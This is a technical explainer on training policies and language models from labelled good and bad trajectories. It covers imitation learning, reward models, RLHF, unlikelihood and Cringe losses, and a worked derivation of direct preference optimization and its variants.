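# Training policies on good and bad trajectories: contrastive, preference and unlikelihood objectives

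## Policies, trajectories and the ways of labelling them

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each action available in a given situation. The actions might be words for a chatbot or motor commands for a robot. One way to train a policy is to collect whole episodes of behaviour, have someone mark them as good or bad, and adjust the network so that the good episodes become more likely and the bad ones less likely. Developers train language-model assistants this way, and researchers in robotics and simulated control use the same idea to learn from recordings of mixed quality.

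Researchers were already training agents on human ratings and rankings around 2010, mostly in small problems with hand-designed features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the approach up to neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, made it the standard way to train assistants, and ChatGPT later used nearly the same method. Training recipes in 2026 have more parts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes preference training alongside large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and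 some developers finish by merging several specialist models into one.

### States, actions and trajectories

A state is the information a policy has when it chooses, and an action is what it chooses. In Lambert's thermostat example, the state is the room's temperature, the actions are "heater on" and "heater off", and the policy gives each action a probability at every temperature. A trajectory, written τ, is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode.

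For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, each action is the next token, and the trajectory is one complete response. Lambert, like many who write about language models, often treats the whole response as a single action, since it usually gets a single score. The response has the same probability under either definition of an action.

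That probability is a product. The episode starts in some state s₀ with probability ρ(s₀); at each step t the policy π picks action aₜ, and the environment then moves to a new state with probability p:

P(τ) = ρ(s₀) · ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which separates into two parts:

log P(τ) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + { log ρ(s₀) + Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) }

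The terms in the curly brackets don't depend on the policy. For example, how fast a room warms with the heater on depends on the room, not the policy. A training algorithm therefore needs only the log-probabilities of the actions to make a recorded trajectory more or less likely. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) use this step in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* to score whole trajectories in simulated control tasks without modelling the dynamics. In text, the bracketed terms are zero once the prompt is fixed, because adding a given token always leads to the same next state, and the log of 1 is zero.

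The bracket also cancels when we compare two policies on the same trajectory. Let π_ref be a reference policy, a frozen network that is usually a copy of the starting model. The trajectory's log-probability under π minus its log-probability under π_ref is then Σₜ log [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)]. This quantity, the log-ratio score, is positive if training has made the trajectory more likely and negative if less likely.

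Logs are also needed in practice, because multiplying many token probabilities gives very small numbers. If a model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 7 in ten billion.

### Imitation by maximum likelihood

Behaviour cloning, the simplest training method, copies good examples and ignores bad ones. It fits a policy to make the actions in a demonstrator's trajectories as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log π(a | s) over the dataset. The environment terms in a trajectory's probability don't depend on the policy, so fitting the actions one by one is equivalent to maximum-likelihood estimation over entire trajectories. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) calls behaviour cloning the most prevalent policy-learning method in current work on imitation. *A Gradient Analysis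 Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) describes the same loss as the long-standing objective for language models.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, used that fact to revisit an old worry that a cloned policy's small mistake may take it to a state the demonstrator never visited, where it makes a larger one. Earlier analyses concluded that the number of demonstrations needed could grow with the square of the episode's length. Foster and colleagues proved that with the logarithmic loss this number grows only linearly, and doesn't grow at all if the total reward stays bounded as episodes get longer. These results hold for a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state and a policy class that contains the demonstrator and shares parameters across time steps. If the demonstrator acts at random, the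 quadratic growth can return. In their experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap to the demonstrator did not widen with longer episodes.

Imitation is therefore a stronger baseline than its reputation suggests, if the demonstrations are good. Often they are not, and the 2026 paper on data quality starts from datasets that mix optimal and erroneous demonstrations. Maximum likelihood training does not distinguish between the two. If the cup is dropped in three out of ten demonstrations of an otherwise identical task, a policy that fits the data well will drop it about three times in ten.

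An engineer can delete the failures and imitate the rest, which is success conditioning (see "What failures add to imitating successes"), but this uses the labels only to discard data. Tuan and Wang point to another limitation, which is that training only on correct examples raises the probability of the correct token without controlling how the remaining probability is distributed, so it may spread over the other tokens in unintended ways.

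### What the labels record

A **preference pair** is two trajectories for the same task, one marked as better. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer. Ziegler and colleagues turned to comparisons after finding that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and their synthetic tests suggested that comparisons carried almost as much information as scores. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

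Pairs are noisy. The InstructGPT training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A pair also doesn't measure absolute quality. As Lambert notes, the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative, so both answers in a valid pair can be wrong.

An **unpaired label** marks a single trajectory as desirable or undesirable without pairing it with another. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply collect such labels. Gong and colleagues derive them from logged data. They set a limit on an episode's total cost, which measures unsafe behaviour, and treat episodes within the limit as safe. They label the highest-reward safe episodes desirable, and label the lowest-reward safe episodes and all episodes over the limit undesirable. Safe episodes with rewards in between can be left unlabelled.

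A **numerical reward** is a number given at every step or once at the end. Lambert's thermostat receives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. For a mathematics problem or code, a verifier (a program or model that grades finished work) may return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

It is easy to turn numerical scores into labels with a threshold, and to turn labels into pairs by matching any desirable trajectory with an undesirable one for the same task. The reverse is harder, because a pair does not record whether both trajectories were acceptable or how much better one was than the other.

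### Fitting a reward model, then optimising it

The established way to train on preference pairs is to first learn a numerical reward from the comparisons, then train the policy to maximize it.

For the learning stage, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each trajectory has a hidden score r and that the chance of preferring one over another depends only on the difference:

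P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = e^r(τ₁) / (e^r(τ₁) + e^r(τ₂)) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so comparisons alone cannot fix where zero lies. A neural network, the reward model, supplies the scores, and training minimises −log σ(r(τ⁺) − r(τ⁻)) over the pairs, with τ⁺ the preferred trajectory and τ⁻ the other.

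In control tasks, a clip's score is usually the sum of the rewards at its steps. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) object to this in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, a clip of a robot moving towards the goal without reaching it scores the same as a clip of the robot moving away, yet a person would surely prefer the first. They propose that people judge how far each action falls short of the best available one, and they cite studies in which that account fits human choices better. Another weakness is that, under Bradley–Terry, errors become vanishingly rare as the gap between two clips' scores grows, whereas people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues addressed this by assuming that 10% of answers were random.

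The second stage is reinforcement learning, that is, training by trial and reward. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that score well. A penalty keeps the policy near the reference:

maximise E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

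KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)], summed over every outcome y

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the penalty, it equals the average log-ratio score of the policy's own responses, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(π ‖ π_ref) becomes large when the policy gives high probability to responses that were very unlikely under the reference. Lambert derives that maximum-likelihood imitation minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, from the data to the policy. This version becomes large when the policy gives very low probability to something in the data.

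Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied and stops the policy from producing text on which the reward model's scores mean little. In their style tasks it also helped define the task, since labellers judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

The method can work with few human labels. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Their summarisers, trained on 60,000 human labels, mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written reference summaries, though not to the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some labellers were treating copied text as a quick sign of accuracy, a shortcut that a reward model trained on their labels would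 also learn.

The two stages also require training and running several networks. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs (see "Learning from pairs: raising one trajectory above another").

### On-policy and offline data

On-policy data are trajectories produced by the policy being trained. Offline data were collected earlier, perhaps from other policies or from people. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes a strict offline setting, in which the learner has a fixed set of trajectories and some preferences between segments of them, and cannot interact with the environment again. According to Lambert, people who work on language models use "on-policy" more loosely, to include preference data that come from the current family of models.

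Trajectories can be collected online even when labels are collected offline. In the offline variant that Ziegler and colleagues tested, the policy generated fresh responses throughout reinforcement learning, but every human comparison concerned text from the original model. In the online variant, labellers kept judging new output and the reward model was retrained on their judgements. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online policy 71% of the time. The variants performed about equally on the style tasks, perhaps because those tasks needed so little data. The likely danger with offline labels is that the policy moves away from the text on which the reward model was trained, making the scores unreliable when optimisation relies on them most.

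### A case with three responses

Real trajectories are too numerous to follow by hand, so later sections return to a case small enough to work through. There is one prompt and there are three possible responses:

| Response | Starting probability | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bad | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unlabelled | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so every log-ratio score starts at zero. The unlabelled response represents everything nobody has judged, which for a language model is almost every response it could give. It may be excellent or gibberish. A practical example is *SafeMIL* (2025), which learns safe control from some trajectories marked as non-preferred and a larger unlabelled set that mixes acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

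The three probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever the bad response loses, the others gain. If the bad response's probability falls to zero and the good response takes all of it, the probabilities of the good, bad and unlabelled responses become 0.5, 0 and 0.5. If the unlabelled response takes it instead, they become 0.2, 0 and 0.8, and the policy is no more likely to give the good response than before. The KL penalty does not rule out this second policy, because its divergence from the reference is about 0.38, compared with 0.46 for the first.

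Tuan and Wang group together several language-model losses that reward good examples and penalise bad ones, and find that they shift probability in quite different ways. Gong and colleagues consider the most direct objective, which adds the log-probabilities of the desirable trajectories and subtracts those of the undesirable ones. They reject it partly because a log-probability has no lower limit, so the objective can keep improving forever as a bad trajectory's probability shrinks towards zero. A replacement needs a different formula for how well a policy resembles the good trajectories and differs from the bad ones.

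## Lowering the probability of bad sequences: unlikelihood training

The simplest way to discourage a bad response is to add log p to the loss that training minimises, where p is the response's probability. Gong and colleagues rejected this kind of penalty partly because log p has no lower limit. In the three-response case, the bad response starts at p = 0.3, where log p is −1.2. Cutting p to one in a million takes log p to −13.8, and cutting it again to one in a trillion takes it to −27.6. The second cut lowers the loss by more than the first, even though it makes no practical difference because the policy already almost never gave the response.

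The matching term for a good response, −log p, can't fall below zero. In a loss that adds the two terms, an optimiser can therefore always lower the total by reducing the bad response's probability far enough, even if the good response's probability also falls. If the good response's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.002, its term rises by 4.6, but the total loss still falls if the bad response's probability drops by a factor of more than 100.

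### A penalty with a floor

The unlikelihood loss replaces log p with −log(1 − p), the ordinary log loss on the event that the policy does something else. It is 0.36 at p = 0.3, falls to its minimum of zero at p = 0, and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

The two penalties also differ in how hard they pull on log p. The direct penalty always pulls with a force of 1, whatever the probability. Differentiating −log(1 − p) with respect to log p gives p/(1 − p), the odds of the bad response, so unlikelihood pulls on our bad response with a force of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A network doesn't adjust log p directly, however. It adjusts logits, the raw scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities, and a small change in an option's logit moves its log p by 1 − p times as much. Multiplying by 1 − p gives the push on the logit:

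| Probability of the bad option | Direct penalty: force on log p | Unlikelihood: force on log p | Direct penalty: push on logit | Unlikelihood: push on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The direct penalty pushes hardest on options whose probability is already low, while unlikelihood does so on those whose probability is still high. Some later methods, such as negative preference optimization, also limit the penalty, but by measuring p against a reference policy (see "Learning from separate labels: classifying trajectories as desirable or undesirable").

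The gradient of the unlikelihood loss with respect to the logits is bounded, although papers disagree about whether it can blow up. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) attributes instability to the upward push on the logits of the options that aren't being penalized. Each push equals that option's probability times p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the penalized option. This fraction has no upper limit, but the other options' probabilities add up to only 1 − p, so their combined push is p. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) proves the equivalent result that the pushes on all the logits have a total size of 2p. The loss itself is unbounded, and implementations often cap p just below 1 to avoid taking the log of zero.

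The other options share the upward push in proportion to their current probabilities. In the three-response case, the unlabelled response gets 0.21 of it and the good response 0.09, so a penalty alone mostly pushes up the unlabelled response (see "Where probability goes when a bad trajectory is pushed down").

### Training away repetition

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves, a problem they attributed to the maximum-likelihood objective. With greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, about 43% of the n-grams (runs of n tokens) in their baseline model's continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. One continuation about a song's lyrics listed a few languages and then repeated "Portuguese" over and over.

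Token-level unlikelihood training works on ordinary training text. At each position, the loss is the usual −log p for the true next token, plus a penalty of −α log(1 − p) for each negative candidate, which is any other token that has already appeared in the passage. Here p is the model's probability for the token in question, and α sets the weight of the penalty. If the text so far is "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat", the candidates are "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". The method needs no labels, but the candidates are a crude guess at what is bad, since many earlier words would be good continuations.

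This version trains only on passages that people wrote, but a deployed model continues its own text, where one repetition makes another more likely. The sequence-level method therefore takes a 50-token opening from the training data and has the model decode 100 more tokens greedily. It marks each token that belongs to an n-gram that appeared earlier in the text, and applies −log(1 − p) to the marked tokens. About half the updates use this loss, and the rest use the model's original training loss to preserve its ability to write.

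Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, for up to 150,000 updates. Sequence-level fine-tuning added 1,500. They measured the share of repeated 4-grams under greedy decoding and under beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations in play. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better:

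| Training | Repeats, greedy | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, then sequence-level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

The human figure was 0.6%. Most of the improvement came from the short sequence-level stage, which used about 1% as many updates as the original training. The same fine-tuning cut GPT-2's repeats from 50.6% to 4.2%. Penalising tokens picked at random from the model's continuation also worked, though less well. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from lowering the model's confidence in its greedy choices in general, rather than from penalising repeats specifically.

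Crowdworkers found text from the model trained with both stages more natural than the baseline's in 82% of comparisons. However, both models used beam search, the decoding method that makes the baseline repeat itself most. The baseline was harder to beat when it used nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens. In those comparisons, crowdworkers preferred the unlikelihood model 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant, and a smaller group of language researchers preferred it 83% of the time.

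### Why "sequence-level" still means token by token

The name "sequence-level unlikelihood" is a little misleading. The model decodes a whole sequence, but the loss is still made up of separate penalties on individual tokens. The pseudocode in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) averages these penalties over the continuation.

A single unlikelihood penalty, −log(1 − p), on the whole sequence would have almost no effect. If the policy gives each token of a 100-token bad response a probability of 0.9, the complete response has a probability of only about 0.00003. The penalty's gradient with respect to the sequence's log-probability, p/(1 − p) in magnitude, is then also about 0.00003. Each token's log-probability gets the same gradient, because the sequence's log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A separate penalty on each token gives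 a gradient of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is more than 300,000 times as large, and still over 3,000 times as large after dividing by 100 to average over the response. The penalty's floor at zero makes unlikelihood safe, but almost every long response is already so improbable that a sequence-level penalty starts near that floor, where its gradient is tiny.

ExMATE, short for exponential maximum average treatment effect, is a different bounded penalty. Tuan, Albalak and colleagues (2022), in *CausalDialogue*, designed it to make chatbots respond to small changes in what the other person has just said. Their dataset contains conversations that branch, taken from the script of a role-playing game and extended by crowdworkers. A good example is a reply y after the line x that prompted it. The bad example is the same reply after a line x′ from another branch. The loss is

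−log P(y | x) + exp(log P(y | x′))

The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the penalty is the probability of the misplaced reply. Its gradient with respect to log P also equals this probability, so it never exceeds 1. Tuan and colleagues added the exponential because the gradient of a logarithm alone is so steep near zero that the penalty would have dominated the loss.

Written this way, ExMATE has the same weakness on long replies, with a force of 0.00003 in the 100-token case. Tuan and Wang instead put the average token log-probability inside the exponential, which makes the penalty the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Here that mean is 0.9, and the force on each token is 0.009. An averaged likelihood term applies a similar force, 0.01, to each token of a good 100-token reply, so the two terms stay in balance at any length.

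The measured effects were small. On DialoGPT, a conversational model, perplexity rose from 18.9 to 19.0, while the gap in perplexity between misplaced and correct replies widened from 2.33 to 2.68. Crowdworkers rated 100 dialogues on a five-point scale. ExMATE scored higher than maximum likelihood on informativeness (3.74 against 3.60) and responsiveness to the previous line (3.40 against 3.36), but lower on coherence (3.59 against 3.63). Tuan and colleagues attribute the loss of coherence to penalising sentences that are natural in themselves.

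Lagutin and colleagues instead kept the token penalties and added reinforcement learning with a reward for the whole continuation, equal to one minus its share of repeated 4-grams. They did this because some faults, such as toxicity, are scored for a complete text, not for particular tokens. On the small GPT-2 model, repeats under greedy decoding fell from 5.6% with unlikelihood alone to between 0.5% and 0.9%, at about the same perplexity. For a continuation that scores below average, their update is a weighted version of the unbounded log p penalty. The damage is limited because the model keeps producing fresh continuations, so one that has become improbable drops out of training (see "Training on the policy's own successes and failures").

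### Choosing which tokens to penalise

Token penalties are strong enough to work, but someone has to choose which tokens to penalize. When an attempt at a mathematics problem fails, most of its tokens are probably fine, and penalizing all of them pushes hardest on the tokens the model is most confident in. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a model to move away from the output of a copy prompted to reason badly, raises this objection. It gives the example of correct punctuation and spaces, where the loss becomes very large because the model's confidence is close to 1.

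*Pivot-SD* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies unlikelihood to only ten tokens of each failed attempt, called pivots. It trains masked diffusion language models, which start from a blank response and fill in each position as they become confident about it. A pivot is a token after which the model's uncertainty about the remaining blanks drops sharply. The loss is the ordinary −log p on pivots in correct attempts, −log(1 − p) on pivots in failed ones, and zero on all other tokens. Training on four attempts at each of 200 questions raised LLaDA-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 31.4% to 37.5% on MATH (competition problems) and from 75.1% to 79.5% on GSM8K (school-level word problems).

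The failures seem to have done most of the work. Training on the correct attempts' pivots alone gave 32.2% and 72.5%, the second of which is below the untrained model, though these figures come from a single run while the full method's are averages of three. Spreading the loss over all the blanks at the selected steps, instead of just the pivots, gave 35.0% and 74.4%. (For other ways of finding the decisive steps, see "Which steps of a long trajectory get the credit or blame".)

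In some tasks a program can identify the bad tokens exactly. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* checks the parser's 32 most probable next tokens against a grammar, computes the total probability m of those the grammar rejects, and adds −log(1 − m) to the training loss. Masking the rejected tokens during training instead would give them no gradient, so the model would never learn to avoid them and would still need the mask at inference.

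Translation is another case where the penalty nearly always falls on tokens that are wrong. A multilingual translation model is given a tag for the target language, but often ignores it when translating between two languages that were never paired in training. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (Zan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) creates bad examples by swapping the tags on correct translations, so that an English sentence might carry the tag for German. Nearly every token except names and punctuation is then wrong for its tag, so it makes sense to sum the token penalties over the whole sentence.

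The tests used language pairs absent from the training data. On the WMT-5 benchmark, 500 updates with the penalty cut the share of output in the wrong language from 62.2% to 2.2% and raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 7.6 to 16.7. The comparison model had the same number of extra updates without the penalty. On the larger OPUS-100 benchmark, the wrong-language share fell from 93.7% to 14.6% and BLEU rose from 3.9 to 15.0. But the baseline on OPUS-100 was very weak, and an earlier method without unlikelihood had already reached a wrong-language share of 16.9% and a BLEU score of 12.9.

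### Choosing what takes the bad token's place

Even with the right tokens marked, the unlikelihood term doesn't say what should replace them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, objected that it can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens along with the correct one. Their contrastive token objective compares each negative token with the true next token directly. With z for a token's logit, the loss at one step is

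log(1 + Σ exp(z_negative − z_true)), summed over the negative tokens

Minimising this loss raises the true token's logit, lowers the negatives' logits, and leaves all others unchanged. The negatives are the preceding 60 tokens, excluding any that match the true next token, and a repeated token counts once for each occurrence. Training adds this loss to the ordinary likelihood loss.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the small GPT-2 model on Wikitext-103 and compared repeated 4-grams under greedy decoding. The rate was 50.9% for ordinary GPT-2, 14.4% for unlikelihood training with both stages, and 0.8% for the contrastive objective, which is lower than the 1.1% in human text. The contrastive objective raised perplexity from 18.0 to 18.7 on 512-token passages and from 26.0 to 64.0 on 50-token passages, compared with 27.4 for unlikelihood on the shorter passages. They describe the increase as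 minor, which is true only of the longer passages. The comparison on repetition isn't entirely even, since they trained the two-stage unlikelihood model at a tenth of the learning rate. At the higher rate, it produced ungrammatical repetitions.

This objective needs to know the correct token, which is available in ordinary text but not when all one has is a reply that a user disliked. The Cringe loss, from Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, fills the gap with the model's own guess. For each token of a bad sequence, it samples an alternative from the model's most probable tokens at that point, leaving out the bad token itself, and minimises

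log(1 + exp(z_bad − z_alternative))

This equals −log σ(z_alternative − z_bad), which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models but compares the logits of two tokens instead of the rewards of two trajectories. Good sequences get the usual likelihood loss. After one round of training, the model generates new responses, a classifier marks them as good or bad, and training repeats on the enlarged dataset.

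Adolphs and colleagues tested the Cringe loss on a 400-million-parameter chatbot's replies to toxic messages. The original model gave safe replies 59.4% of the time. Unlikelihood training raised this to 86.7%, one round of Cringe to 94.5%, and two or more rounds to 99.9%. Performance on ordinary conversation did not fall. The same classifier labelled the training data for the later rounds and graded the results, which inflates the last figure, but Cringe also did better when a separate toxicity detector was used. On open-ended conversations where people had marked each reply as good or bad, Cringe had almost no advantage over unlikelihood training. Overlap with good human replies was 17.8 for Cringe and 17.5 for unlikelihood, against 14.9 for the original model. Cringe also assumes that the model's own alternatives are good enough to be worth promoting.

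A 2026 experiment shows how much the choice of replacement can matter in a modern model. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which they often still answered "Madrid". The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B-IT in several ways on one set of factual questions and tested it on held-out questions from the same set. They recorded how often the answer changed, and how often a changed answer was still of the right kind, in this case a city. They also scored diversity as one minus the share of the most common answer in each category:

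| Training | Answer changed | Changed answer of the right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 100% | 8.0% |
| Direct preference optimization | 100% | 42.8% | 73.6% |
| Adaptive logit inversion | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% |

Unlikelihood training almost eliminated the original answer, with hardly any loss on general benchmarks (an average of 77.95, against 78.04 before training), but nearly half the new answers were the wrong kind of answer. Direct preference optimization gave the right kind even less often, although it trains on pairs that include a preferred answer. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates chosen answers, instead gave the same few replies again and again. Yoon and colleagues' method, adaptive logit inversion, avoids both problems by training towards a full distribution.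 It amplifies the change that the word "not" already makes to the model's logits until another answer is clearly the most likely.

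## Learning from pairs: raising one trajectory above another

A preference pair supplies a better response to replace the bad one, whereas an unlikelihood penalty only penalises the bad one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived its loss from the two-stage method of fitting a reward model and then optimising the policy against it. In theory both methods have the same optimum, but in practice DPO is supervised training on a fixed set of pairs.

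### Deriving the DPO loss

For each prompt, the reinforcement-learning stage maximises

E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one average:

−β · E[ log (π(τ) / π_ref(τ)) − r(τ)/β ]

Now define a policy π* that multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

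π*(τ) = π_ref(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

Rewriting the average in terms of π* gives

−β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*. The optimum is therefore the reference policy with every response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. Suppose the rewards in the three-response case are 1 for the good response, −1 for the bad one and 0 for the unlabelled one. With β = 1, Z is 1.154 and the optimal probabilities are 0.471, 0.096 and 0.433. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the good response's probability to 0.9999.

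Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(τ) = β log [π*(τ) / π_ref(τ)] + β log Z

The reward equals β times the optimal policy's log-ratio score, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In the example with β = 1, the good response's log-ratio score is log(0.471/0.2) = 0.857 and the constant, log Z, is 0.143, which add up to the reward of 1.

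The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same β log Z, and it cancels. If s(τ) is the log-ratio score under the policy in training, the loss on a pair is

−log σ( β s(τ⁺) − β s(τ⁻) )

This is the reward model's loss with β s(τ) in place of r(τ), and researchers accordingly call β s(τ) the implicit reward. (How good a reward it makes is a matter for "What these objectives share with reward models, and where they differ".)

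### The weight in the gradient

Differentiating the loss with respect to the policy's parameters gives

−β · σ( β s(τ⁻) − β s(τ⁺) ) · [ ∇ log π(τ⁺) − ∇ log π(τ⁻) ]

A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the other's. The sigmoid in front of the bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering. It is 0.5 on every pair at the start, when the policy is a copy of the reference. It rises towards 1 as the rejected response's implicit reward increases relative to the preferred response's, and falls towards 0 as it decreases.

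How soon the weight fades depends on β. At 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it falls to 0.01 only when the two log-ratio scores are 46 apart. Across two 200-token responses, that gap requires an average log-probability shift of only about 0.12 per token in each. The weight also stays high on a pair that the labeller ranked wrongly and the policy ranks correctly. Such pairs can't be rare, given how often InstructGPT's labellers disagreed.

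Without the weight, the update raises the log-probability of the good trajectory and lowers that of the bad one, which is the direct log p penalty with no floor. The reference policy appears only in the weight, so deleting the weight also removes everything that ties the policy to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues tried this as a baseline and called it unlikelihood, although it is not the penalty that Welleck and colleagues introduced under that name. They kept the baseline in an experiment on film reviews, where GPT-2 Large had to continue openings of two to eight tokens with positive sentiment. They dropped it from summarisation and dialogue because its output was mostly meaningless. For one Reddit post about a relationship, the summary was the word "girl" followed by dozens of repetitions of "when". They attributed this to the unconstrained minimisation of likelihood.

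In the three-response case with β = 1, DPO's numbers look like this:

| | Good | Bad | Unlabelled | Gap in log-ratio scores | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Later in training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.18 | 0.201 |
| Another possible outcome | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.50 | 0.18 | 0.201 |

In the middle row, the good response's log-ratio score is log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 and the bad one's is log(0.1/0.3) = −1.10, a gap of 1.50. The loss depends only on this gap, and so only on the ratio of the good response's probability to the bad one's. The last row has the same ratio and therefore the same loss, but the policy hardly ever gives the good response. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studies such falls in the preferred response's probability, which it calls likelihood displacement (see "Where probability goes when a bad trajectory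 is pushed down").

### Other losses on the same gap

If labellers always prefer the same response, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO belongs to a family of losses that apply different classification losses to the scaled gap, g = β s(τ⁺) − β s(τ⁻). DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−g)). *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − g), which is zero once the gap reaches 1, though the original version leaves out the reference policy and adds an imitation term (see "What failures add to imitating successes"). Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the squared loss, (g − 1)², which also penalises gaps above 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) argues for IPO on the grounds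 that DPO has lost the regularising effect of a separate reward model and can end up always giving the same response. IPO's reward is the average chance of beating a response from some fixed policy, so it can't exceed 1, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward has to be infinite to explain a preference that never varies.

| Scaled gap g | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC) | Squared (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
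| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0 | 16 |

The choice of curve seems to matter less than this table suggests. Tang and colleagues compared several curves in a controlled setting and on summarisation, and found similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference once they had tuned β for each. Later variants mostly adjust the margin. *AMaPO* (2025) describes one that requires a larger gap on pairs where a separate reward model estimates a larger difference in quality, which brings back the reward model that DPO removed.

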